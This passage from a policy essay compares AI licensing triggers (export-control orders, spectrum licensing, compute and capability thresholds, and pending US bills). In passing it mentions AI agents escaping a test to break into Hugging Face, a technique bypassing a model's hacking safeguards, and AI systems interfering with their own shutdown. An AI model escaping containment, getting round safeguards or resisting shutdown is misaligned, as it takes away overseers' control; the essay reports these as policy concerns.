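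Foreign availability explains most of the increases in the supercomputer threshold, since limiting exports of American machines achieves little if buyers can assemble equivalents in their own countries. The Diffusion Rule exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, which applied the same idea without requiring an official to change the threshold.

It is less clear how to apply the test to Fable. If the concern was the handful of flaws in the demonstration, equivalents were easy to find, as Anthropic argued. If officials feared that the technique would unlock Fable's full hacking ability, they needed to compare that ability with the best available elsewhere, and the best open models were months behind. Anthropic had a commercial reason to choose the narrower comparison, but the government never published the evidence for the broader one.

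China may now restrict some of the foreign supply itself. On 16 October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that the draft would cover installing a restricted model overseas but not offering it to foreigners through a website, app or programming interface. Lutnick's order did nearly the reverse, restricting that kind of use. Under China's draft, technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

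If Beijing used simplified licensing to delay the strongest open releases, American limits on closed models would stay effective for longer. The Chinese commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable, so Beijing may not plan to do this. Either way, the effectiveness of an American threshold would depend partly on Chinese licensing decisions.

### Slow rules and sudden orders

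The government took a year to change its published chip limit after Nvidia designed around the first rule, and more than five years to change the supercomputer metric, while a letter took effect in 90 minutes. When Nvidia's H20 turned out to be useful to Chinese companies, the government also stopped sales by letter, in April 2025, then reversed that decision in the summer. By January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security had moved some chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, according to its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

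Speed can matter a lot. If a model let anyone hack into hospitals, waiting for public comments on a draft rule would be indefensible, and so would publishing the bypass technique. A letter can also cover any model, whatever its training compute, so it could even apply to Model D, the protein-design model that most thresholds miss.

Companies have to guess what the next letter will require. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (Brennan Center, 2026) points out that the order against Anthropic came ten days after Executive Order 14409 had promised a process for testing models, before that process could have existed. Other developers couldn't learn from the order which ability was too dangerous or how strong a safeguard had to be. Foreign companies learned that a tool they relied on could be cut off in one evening. Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe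 releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

Mayer Brown points to an existing option between a letter and a permanent rule. BIS can use a temporary category, 0Y521, to control items quickly before it has written a proper entry on the list. It has to publish what it is controlling, and the control lapses after a year unless officials renew it. An entry that named the worrying capabilities would give developers much of the notice that De Mooy wanted from the White House framework, while BIS worked out a permanent threshold.

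## What does spectrum licensing show about licensing by context?

Export officials start with an item's performance and then consider the buyer and the destination. Radio regulators have relied on context for longer. In the United States, whether someone may transmit depends on the combination of frequency, power, place and purpose.

Radio licences exist to prevent interference. *The Invisible Infrastructure*, a 2026 overview from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), explains that frequencies don't run out with use. But when two people transmit on the same frequency in the same place at the same time, a receiver may be unable to separate the signals. Every radio picks up some noise, so the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates all spectrum users except federal agencies, acts against "harmful" interference, the kind that stops a service from working.

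### Four kinds of permission

| Form | What the user needs | Protection from other users |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive licence | A licence for set frequencies in a set area, usually bought at auction | Strong |
| Unlicensed use | Only an approved device, such as a Wi-Fi router | None |
| Shared band | An approved device that takes instructions from a database | Depends on the user's tier |
| Experimental licence | Permission for a limited time, often outside the normal rules | None |

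Unlicensed use of spectrum depends on equipment authorisation, which moves the check from the user to the manufacturer. For a Wi-Fi router, a laboratory tests a sample against the FCC's technical limits and a certification body approves the model. Anyone can then buy and use that model without a licence. A maker that later raises the router's maximum power generally needs a new approval.

The FCC's experimental licences let engineers try things its ordinary rules forbid, provided they don't disrupt other spectrum users. Universities and research laboratories can get a five-year licence that covers many experiments. They have to post a notice online at least ten days before each one and name a "stop buzzer" contact, someone the FCC can reach at any time to shut the experiment down.

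### A router and a base station

The limit for an outdoor Wi-Fi access point in the 5.15–5.25 GHz band is 1 watt with an antenna gain of up to 6 dBi, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *47 C.F.R. § 15.407*. Gain measures how strongly an antenna concentrates its signal in one direction, and the effective power in that direction is

effective power = transmitter power × 10^(gain/10)

An antenna with a gain of 6 dBi gives a 1-watt transmitter an effective power of about 4 watts. If the manufacturer fits a 9 dBi antenna, it must cut the transmitter to about half a watt to keep the effective power at 4 watts. The rule also caps the transmitter at 50 milliwatts in any one megahertz, which is 0.2 watts of effective power with a 6 dBi antenna.

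A mobile base station in the 3.7–3.98 GHz band may use 1,640 watts of effective power per megahertz, about 8,200 times as much as a household router. In open air a signal weakens with the square of the distance, so the base station's signal is as strong at 9 kilometres as the router's is at 100 metres (√8,200 ≈ 91). Walls, hills and the difference in frequency change the figure a lot, but the gap in reach helps explain why the phone company needs a licence for a whole region and a household with a router doesn't need one.

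Power limits also depend on location and direction. Base stations in thinly populated counties may use twice the power allowed elsewhere. The outdoor Wi-Fi device may send only 125 milliwatts of effective power upwards at steep angles, because satellites also use the band.

### Coase and the hearings

From 1927, officials held hearings when several applicants wanted the same frequency, and gave it for free to whoever they thought would best serve the "public interest". The economist Ronald Coase attacked this system in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959) and argued for selling the rights instead.

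The Supreme Court reasoned in 1943 that the government had to control radio stations because their number was naturally limited. *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2009) recounts Coase's reply that land and labour are also scarce, and prices allocate them. He argued that officials had confused how people should use a frequency with who should hold it. Coase thought the government could define the rights, sell them and let the holders bargain. A station might then pay its neighbour to put up with more noise. He wrote that "the aim should be to maximize output", not to eliminate interference.

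When Coase presented the idea of selling spectrum rights to the FCC, the first question was "Tell us, Professor, is this all a big joke?", according to Reason's *Ronald Coase vs. the Broadcast Monopolists*. Congress allowed lotteries before it allowed auctions. In the 1980s, nearly 400,000 applications came in for about 1,400 cellular licences, many from companies that existed only to enter the lottery. *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (Hazlett, 1998) estimates that $500 million to $1 billion was wasted on applying. The first auction, in July 1994, sold ten paging licences for $617 million in five days.

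Auctions settled who got the licences, but the government still decides how much spectrum to license and how much to leave unlicensed. Some of Coase's followers oppose unlicensed bands because nobody owns them. *Coase and WiFi* (2015), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that they misread Coase, who wanted regulators to compare the real costs of each arrangement, and that Wi-Fi does well on that comparison. Wi-Fi carries a large share of internet traffic, and it would never have developed if every household had needed to apply for a frequency.

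### Discounts for small bidders

Auctions favour companies with money, so Congress told the FCC in 1993 to make sure small businesses could take part. The FCC's main tool is the bidding credit, a discount on the winning bid. In a 2014 auction, firms with average annual revenue of up to $15 million got 25% off, and those with up to $40 million got 15% off.

In the 1990s the FCC reserved some mobile-phone licences for smaller firms, and the early results were poor. *Small Bidders in License Auctions for Wireless Personal Communications Services* (Musick, 2005), a Congressional Budget Office study, traces these licences. The firms could pay in subsidised instalments, which seems to have encouraged them to bid more than they could afford. In the first big sale, winners handed back licences covering a third of the capacity on offer. Others went bankrupt and fought the FCC in court for years while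 the frequencies sat unused. Some analysts put the loss to consumers at nearly $40 billion.

The FCC then dropped the instalments and split the licences into smaller pieces, and no small winner in the 1999 resale defaulted. But by 2004 those winners had transferred more than 40% of the capacity to larger companies. Musick suspects that big networks are cheaper to run, which a discount can't change. The study didn't measure the benefits of having more competitors.

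Discounts also attract companies that aren't small. Two "very small businesses" named Northstar and SNR appeared just before the 2014 auction and got nearly all their money from the satellite-television company DISH. They won 702 of the 1,611 licences sold and claimed $3.3 billion in credits. The FCC's *Enhancing National Security Through the Auction of AWS-3 Spectrum Licenses* (2025) describes how the agency refused the credits because DISH controlled both firms in practice, and how the litigation lasted until 2023. The two firms defaulted on 197 licences, leaving much of that spectrum idle for nearly a decade. Since 2015 the FCC has capped the total discount each bidder can get.

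The control tests in the state AI laws would have to cover arrangements like DISH's, especially if companies that crossed the revenue threshold ever had to wait for a licence instead of filing paperwork.

### Sharing the 3.5 GHz band

US Navy radars use frequencies around 3.5 GHz, mostly along the coasts and not all the time. In 2015 the FCC opened the band to others as the Citizens Broadband Radio Service, with three tiers:

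- Existing users, mainly the radars, come first and can displace everybody else.
- Priority licensees bought rights to channels in particular counties at a 2020 auction. They must give way to the Navy but get protection from the third tier.
- General users pay nothing for a licence and take whatever is free.

A radio in either commercial tier reports its location to a Spectrum Access System, an online database run by a private company. The database assigns it a channel and a maximum power. When coastal sensors detect a Navy radar, the database has five minutes to move nearby radios to other channels or silence them. A radio can lose its permission within hours even if it hasn't moved, and no person has to review the decision.

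CBRS seems to have worked technically. Technology Policy Institute's *CBRS in 2026*, a summary of an expert panel, says the band had over 430,000 devices in more than 80% of US counties and no reported interference incidents. The claim about interference came from a panellist at a cable-industry group, whose members use the band. *Citizens Broadband Radio Users Depend on Free Tier, New America Says* (Neenan, 2026) reports that 96.3% of the radios were in the free tier in July 2026. The users include school districts and factories that might never have bid for a licence.

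There is more disagreement about whether the band is a success. Much of its use is ordinary wireless service that could run elsewhere, and its low power limits mean a rural network needs more towers. Priority licences sold for 22 cents per megahertz per person covered, compared with 73 or 74 cents in the neighbouring 3.45 GHz band. The economist Paroma Sanyal, one of the panellists, attributed the gap more to uncertainty about how the rules would work than to sharing itself.

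The system also depends on very few administrators. Google will stop running its database in June 2027, and Federated Wireless already had about 85% of the market a year earlier, according to *CBRS Users Should Plan Early for a Spectrum Manager Switch, Federated Says* (Neenan, 2026).

### Where the comparison breaks down

Radio engineers can measure interference, and the person whose call drops notices at once. The harm usually stays within range of the transmitter and ends when somebody switches it off. A regulator can therefore set a generous limit, wait for complaints and tighten it.

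Harm from AI models is often harder to detect, trace and stop than radio interference. An applicant whom Model C, the hiring tool, rejects unfairly may never find out, though an auditor with enough records could measure the pattern. Someone who used Model B to break into a hospital's network could be in any country, and the developer can't switch off copies of the model. Relying on complaints would be a bad way to regulate a model that could help a novice make a pathogen.

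Even in radio, officials find it hard to agree in advance on what is safe. In January 2022 Verizon and AT&T held back new 5G signals near airports because aviation officials feared they would interfere with aircraft altimeters, although the FCC had concluded in 2020 that its limits were adequate. ICLE argues that planning for the worst case blocks useful services over very unlikely dangers, and wants regulators to weigh probabilities instead. That is good advice where mistakes are reversible, as they mostly are with radio, but applying it to open weights would require a much larger safety margin.

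Scarcity doesn't carry over either. My use of a frequency can block yours, but a million people can run copies of Model B without getting in each other's way. So there is no reason to make AI licences exclusive, and auctioning them would favour the developers who expected the most profit, who may not be the most careful. A government might still want only a few frontier developers because they are easier to supervise, but it would then be choosing to create scarcity. Coase's more general advice still applies. A comparison of licensing with its alternatives should include the expense of running the licensing system and the politics that the old hearings attracted. The unpublished White House framework for AI models risks some of the same political problems.

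### What an AI law could take from radio

The most obvious rule to copy from spectrum licensing is letting people transmit without a license below a safe power limit, which AI compute thresholds already resemble. But the physics linking power to interference doesn't change, while the link between compute and capability shifts every year, so an AI limit needs regular revision. The FCC's antenna rule is also worth copying. It limits the combined output of the transmitter and antenna, so attaching a better antenna doesn't get around the limit. A limit on AI hacking ability could likewise cover a model and its tools together.

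Certification could spare small firms a lot of work. If a vendor had a hiring tool tested and approved, thousands of employers could use it in the approved way without repeating the assessment, as households do with routers. The 20-person firm behind C would not benefit, because it built the tool itself.

Certification works only if the product stays as the laboratory tested it. The FCC requires makers of 5 GHz Wi-Fi devices to stop outsiders from reprogramming them beyond their approved limits. In 2016, TP-Link paid $200,000 after selling routers whose settings let owners exceed the permitted power. B's developer couldn't meet an equivalent rule once the weights were public.

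A research licence could cover a university that trains models like D, the protein designer. It could also cover a company that tests hacking agents, adding to the containment plan modelled on drug trials. One licence could cover a programme of experiments, with advance notice of each experiment and a named person able to stop it. That person can act only if somebody notices a problem, so the licence would also have to require monitoring good enough to catch an escape like the one that reached Hugging Face.

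The 3.5 GHz band suggests that AI permissions could change with conditions, which the EU's fixed list of high-risk uses doesn't provide for. Suppose researchers publish a serious flaw in hospital software. For the two weeks it takes most hospitals to install the fix, Model A's developer could let only vetted defenders ask for help exploiting the flaw, then restore normal access. Because the developer controls the servers, it could make each change within minutes. Somebody would still have to decide when conditions had changed, and a period of heightened security risk is much harder to detect than a Navy radar. This approach wouldn't work for Model B, because people can run a downloaded model without checking with anyone first.

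## Can the triggers be combined, and who would update them?

An AI law could use more than one trigger, just as a radio licence depends on several conditions. Compute thresholds miss Model B, the small open model with strong hacking skills, but a hacking test might catch it. Legislators who want both triggers have to decide whether a model needs a licence when it meets either one or only when it meets both, and who will change the triggers when they stop working.

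### Both conditions or either one

Suppose a compute filter covers 95% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones, while a capability test covers 90% and 5%. If their errors are independent, a law that requires both conditions covers 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of dangerous models and 0.20 × 0.05 = 1% of harmless ones. A law that accepts either condition misses a model only when both triggers miss it, so it covers 1 − 0.05 × 0.10 = 99.5% of dangerous models and 1 − 0.80 × 0.95 = 24% of harmless ones.

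If developers release 1,000 models in a year and 20 of them are dangerous, the rules give roughly these results:

| Rule | Dangerous models covered (of 20) | Harmless models covered (of 980) | Models to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute filter alone | 19 | 196 | None |
| Capability test alone | 18 | 49 | 1,000 |
| Both | 17 | 10 | 215 |
| Either | 20 | 235 | 785 |

Requiring a model to meet both conditions leaves about three dangerous models outside the law each year. Accepting either condition leaves out almost none, but it covers about 12 harmless models for every dangerous one and requires far more testing. If the law requires both, regulators only have to test the 215 models above the compute line. If either is enough, the law already covers those 215, and regulators have to test the remaining 785 to find one more dangerous model.

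Covering 235 harmless models is tolerable if the duty is a short form, but not if it is a licence.

California's SB 1047 moved from an "or" rule to an "and" rule. Under an earlier draft, a model could qualify through either compute or expected performance, while the final bill required both the compute and a cost above $100 million. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper written after Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, explains that the "or" was meant to avoid missing efficient future models and the "and" to avoid covering cheap ones. Under the final bill, fine-tuning a covered model also created a new covered model if it took at least 3×10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million.

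Under the EU's rule, a model can be classed as posing systemic risk if it crosses the compute threshold, and the Commission can also designate models below it. But designation is discretionary, so it catches only the models that officials decide to pursue.

Brundage and colleagues suggest reducing errors by letting technically skilled regulators grant exemptions quickly. That would make a rule triggered by either threshold less burdensome, though someone would still have to review each request.

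### When both triggers miss the same models

The calculation assumed that the two triggers miss dangerous models independently. In practice, they may tend to miss the same ones. The compute filter misses 5% of dangerous models and the test misses 10%. If the test misses every model that the filter misses, requiring both triggers covers 90% of dangerous models, and accepting either covers 95%, the same as the compute filter alone.

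Distilled models could produce this kind of overlap. They take little compute to train, so they fall below the compute threshold. Their developers may be small firms that can't afford thorough tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

Both triggers may also flag the same harmless model, because a large one will often score well on a test of general skill. In the worst case, a rule requiring both triggers would cover 5% of harmless models, or 49 a year instead of 10.

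Efficient methods do more damage by lowering the catch rates. The filter catches 95% of dangerous models at first because most of them need a lot of compute. If, a few years later, half of them come from distillation or better training methods and fall below the compute threshold, the filter will catch only about half. Even if the test still catches 90%, a rule that requires both triggers would then catch only 45%, while a rule that accepts either would catch 95%.

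A law that applies only when both conditions are met therefore becomes outdated as fast as the weaker of the two. That is tolerable if the second condition only spares small firms from paperwork, as the revenue test in California's SB 53 mostly does, but it is a serious flaw in a law meant to stop catastrophic misuse.

### Using the triggers in layers

A layered law attaches a different duty to each trigger. A developer whose model crosses a compute threshold must notify the regulator and test the model. The test results determine which safeguards the model needs. Anyone who uses the model for hiring, lending or medicine must meet the requirements of that sector, whatever the model's size.

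Model A's developer would notify the regulator before training and add protections if the tests found strong hacking skills. A bank that used A to judge loan applications would have separate duties to its applicants. The 20-person firm behind C, the hiring tool, would have only sector duties.

Heim and Koessler support the first two layers. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed something similar. Their bill would make developers above a compute threshold submit models for government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* gives the threshold as 10^26 operations. The Department of Energy would run the tests, and developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request or face fines of at least $1 million a day.

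The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would block new state duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting but preserve state rules on how people use and deploy AI, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Colorado could keep its law on automated decisions, for example.

Some critics reject particular layers. Hooker thinks compute is a poor guide to risk, so the first layer would send the wrong models for testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather start with a company's spending, and they distrust use-based rules. A more complete rejection came in 2023 from three advocacy groups, Accountable Tech, the AI Now Institute and EPIC. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) summarises their plan, which doesn't focus on frontier models. It would enforce existing discrimination,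 consumer and competition law, ban some uses outright, and make developers prove compliance before and after release. This fits the groups' concern with consumers and competition, where training compute gives a regulator very little information.

Layering has the same weakness as requiring both conditions, because models below the compute threshold, such as B, would go untested. A layered law therefore needs an exception, such as a power to call in a small model when benchmark scores or a tip suggest it is dangerous. For an open-weight model, the regulator would have to use that power before release, when it may not know the model exists.

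### Five ways to move the line

| Method | Example | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Number in a statute | SB 53's 10^26 FLOP | The number stays |
| Number a regulator may change | The EU's 10^25 FLOP | The number stays |
| Line tied to the current frontier | Models within a year of the best | The line moves anyway |
| Presumption the developer may rebut | Article 52 of the EU's AI Act | The model stays covered |
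| Expiry date | ARI's nine-year limit | The whole law lapses |

Setting a threshold by statute is slow and politically difficult, but the result has more democratic legitimacy than an agency's rule and gives opponents fewer grounds for a lawsuit. SB 1047 set its cost condition this way, but would have let a state agency reset its compute figure.

An American agency with the power to change a threshold usually has to publish the proposed change, take comments, respond to them, publish the final rule and then wait at least 30 days before it takes effect. *Legal Considerations* puts the time from proposal to final rule at anywhere from several months to several years. White House review of important rules typically adds several months. If a revision takes 18 months and training efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls about 15-fold in the meantime (6^1.5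 ≈ 14.7).

Agencies can skip rulemaking steps for "good cause". The Bureau of Industry and Security waived the 30-day wait for its October 2023 rule on chip sales to China. Congress can also set deadlines or shorten the comment period. But the power to revise a threshold doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it, as the European Commission's long delay over its 10^25 FLOP threshold shows.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official would review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years and could raise them but never lower them. Yet the bill also tells the official to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of gains in algorithmic efficiency. Those gains let smaller models reach the same capability, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the official couldn't do so.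 States probably couldn't cover those smaller models either, because the bill would block their frontier laws.

The sponsors probably made the power one-way to reassure startups that the law will never expand to include them. But legislators could give that reassurance through the revenue and spending tests and allow the compute threshold to move up or down.

**A threshold tied to the current frontier** needs no new vote or rule when models improve, though someone still has to decide which model is the best. *Legal Considerations* proposes a related idea, covering models that regulators don't yet understand. American chemical law works somewhat like this. The Environmental Protection Agency lists the chemicals that companies make or have made in the United States, and a company needs permission to manufacture any other. Models would stop being covered as regulators became familiar with them.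 It would be hard to decide when a model is familiar, since users may discover new abilities months after release.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, but Article 52 lets the developer argue, when it notifies the Commission, that its model exceptionally does not. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

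When test results are clear, this covers the same models as a law that requires both conditions, but the two differ when results are unclear. For example, the model that completed 17 of 40 hacking tasks would not be covered if the regulator had to prove it dangerous, but it stays covered if the developer has to prove it safe.

A presumption can also reduce the problems caused by an outdated threshold, since developers can ask regulators to exempt models that are no longer advanced. But each developer has to ask separately, and Kumar and Manning expect about 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. A presumption also does nothing about dangerous models below the threshold.

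Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group whose blueprint combines compute and spending, would end its whole scheme after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The Government Accountability Office would review each part first. The expiry date would make Congress reconsider the agency's powers, but nine years is far too long to wait to update a compute threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, it would fall about 20,000-fold in that time.

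A shorter expiry on the number alone could work better, depending on what happens if the number isn't renewed. If the whole law stopped applying when the number expired after two years, a company that disliked the law would only have to delay the renewal. SB 1047 had a safer default, under which the old compute figures would have stayed in force if the state agency had missed its deadline to set new ones.

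### What Congress can hand to an agency

For forty years, federal courts followed the *Chevron* doctrine, under which they accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended it in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means and give weight to the agency's view only to the extent that they find it persuasive.

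*Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with a dispute about motors. Congress had let the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the department defined these as motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower wasn't small. In 2011 a court upheld the definition because it found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable. Today a court would choose between the two definitions itself, unless it found that Congress had given the department power to define the term.

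The same could happen to a compute threshold. A federal law could, for example, use SB 1047's earlier wording and cover any model likely to match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 FLOP. If the agency then announced that 10^25 FLOP was enough to match that model, a developer could argue in court that Congress never authorized the agency to change the number.

Congress can avoid that lawsuit by stating plainly that the agency may define the term and update it, but it must then decide how much freedom to give the agency. If the agency may change only the number, it can't adopt a new measure when the old one fails, as MTOPS did for supercomputers. If it may use any measure, opponents can invoke two other doctrines.

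The nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from giving away its lawmaking power. Congress satisfies it by including an "intelligible principle" in the statute to guide the agency. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes under the doctrine only twice, both times in 1935. In a 2019 dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch proposed a stricter version that would let agencies only fill in details. The Court kept the lenient test in June 2025, when it upheld a telephone subsidy programme.

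The major questions doctrine is the bigger threat. It requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress before deciding a matter of great economic or political significance. The Supreme Court used it in 2022 against a rule on power plants' carbon emissions. *Legal Considerations* gives the hypothetical example of a licensing law that lets an agency set the "technical conditions" for frontier models. The agency uses a compute threshold for ten years, until a new kind of system reaches the frontier with very little compute. If the agency then adds a capability test, a sceptical court could hold that Congress never clearly authorised the change.

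ARI's plan would replace its compute threshold with a "workable capabilities-based definition", developed with help from the government's testing centre. If Congress wrote the plan into the statute, it would largely avoid this problem, because the agency wouldn't have to infer the power to switch from compute to capability. Congress would still have to specify which capabilities count, or the definition could become as vague as the one in the White House's unpublished framework.

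### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Trigger | How the line would move |
|---|---|---|
| ARI's blueprint | Compute and training spending | Regular review, then a switch to capability |
| Hadfield's registry | Compute just beyond the largest model | Expected to rise with the frontier |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 FLOP, with heavier duties by revenue and spending | A Commerce official may raise it |
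| AI Kill Switch Act | Compute worth over $100 million and $500 million in revenue | Homeland Security redefines it every year |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Any one of six capabilities | Takes in more models as they improve |

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) uses a compute threshold for an unusual purpose, to mark where the government's knowledge runs out, which may be well below where danger starts. Gillian Hadfield, a law scholar, and two colleagues first proposed a model registry in 2023, with a threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model. Developers would confidentially disclose each model's compute, data, tests and known risks, but wouldn't have to run any particular test. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a new employee may legally work.

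That check gives the registry its power, because lawful customers would have to stop using a model if the government suspended its registration. Registration would therefore work much like a revocable licence. The scheme would work best on closed models sold to businesses. Hadfield leaves open whether a company that downloads an open model for its own use should have to check the registry, and criminals certainly wouldn't check it.

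The FRONTIER Act combines a compute threshold with revenue and spending thresholds that add heavier duties. Every developer above 10^26 FLOP would publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past three years would also register, publish a safety framework and hire an auditor each year. At $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it would also need a government-licensed organisation to judge whether its safeguards were adequate. Representative Scott Franklin argued in a statement from Representative Obernolte's office that tying coverage to research spending keeps the bill focused on a handful of companies.

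Because each tier requires both revenue and spending, a laboratory that had spent $12 billion but sold nothing would owe only the lightest duties. If it never released a model, it would have to report incidents but would have no model reports to publish.

The bill partly makes up for this with an emergency power that depends on risk. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of any frontier model after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds, which seems to rule out another letter like the one that shut off Anthropic's models in June. But the power covers only models above the compute threshold, so it wouldn't apply to B.

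The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), also in the House, would require covered companies to be able to slow or shut down their systems. Its updating rule is almost the opposite of the FRONTIER Act's. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to revise the definitions of covered technology and covered company every year, considering capabilities, deployment, how developers share the weights, the burden on small firms and any other relevant factor. The definitions could therefore expand to cover B one day. The Secretary's discretion is broad enough to invite a major questions challenge, although the explicit instruction to redefine the terms would help the government.

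Under the bill, an incident rather than a test score would trigger a shutdown order. Qualifying incidents include an AI system interfering with its own shutdown, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so the company could argue that the exclusion applied. The government could reply that the test stopped being controlled once the agents got out, but clearer wording in the bill would settle the question.

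Both bills were introduced in July and went to committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) and PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*. They will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January.

ARI notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. In July 2025 Anthropic suggested limiting transparency duties to the largest developers, with example cutoffs of around $100 million in yearly revenue or $1 billion in yearly research or capital spending. Because meeting either cutoff would be enough, this test would cover a laboratory that has no customers but spends enough. The FRONTIER Act leaves such a laboratory in its lowest tier because it requires developers to meet all of its criteria.

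The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, relies on capability alone. It defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). The bill would also ban any system with a "precursor" trait, such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify its own functions (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Advanced AI development would pause until a new department had written safety rules, and developers would then need its approval before releasing a system to the public.

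*Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), from the libertarian magazine *Reason*, points out that a system needs only one of the listed traits to fall under the bill's ban. The first trait is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The sponsors' own press release said that today's models can automate research and circumvent restrictions to hack into computers, so by their account the bill would outlaw models already in use. The ban also covers possessing or funding such a system, with prison terms of up to 20 years.

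Part of the problem is that harmless models are more likely to be flagged when meeting any one test is enough. If six independent tests each wrongly flagged 5% of harmless models, together they would flag 26% (1 − 0.95^6 ≈ 0.26). If vague definitions led each test to flag 30%, together they would flag 88%.

The sponsors may accept broad coverage because they want a pause anyway, though Casar said the bill wouldn't pause all AI. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised them for taking the subject seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at AI that builds better AI. That would avoid the six criteria joined by "or", but a narrower law would have to define AI that builds better AI, which the current bill doesn't do.

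Of the proposals in the table, only the ban would clearly cover B currently, because of its hacking capabilities. On a plain reading, anyone who kept a downloaded copy would be breaking the law. The ban might also cover D, the university's protein-design model, if it could help design a biological weapon. The other four proposals start with compute thresholds, and both models are far below them.
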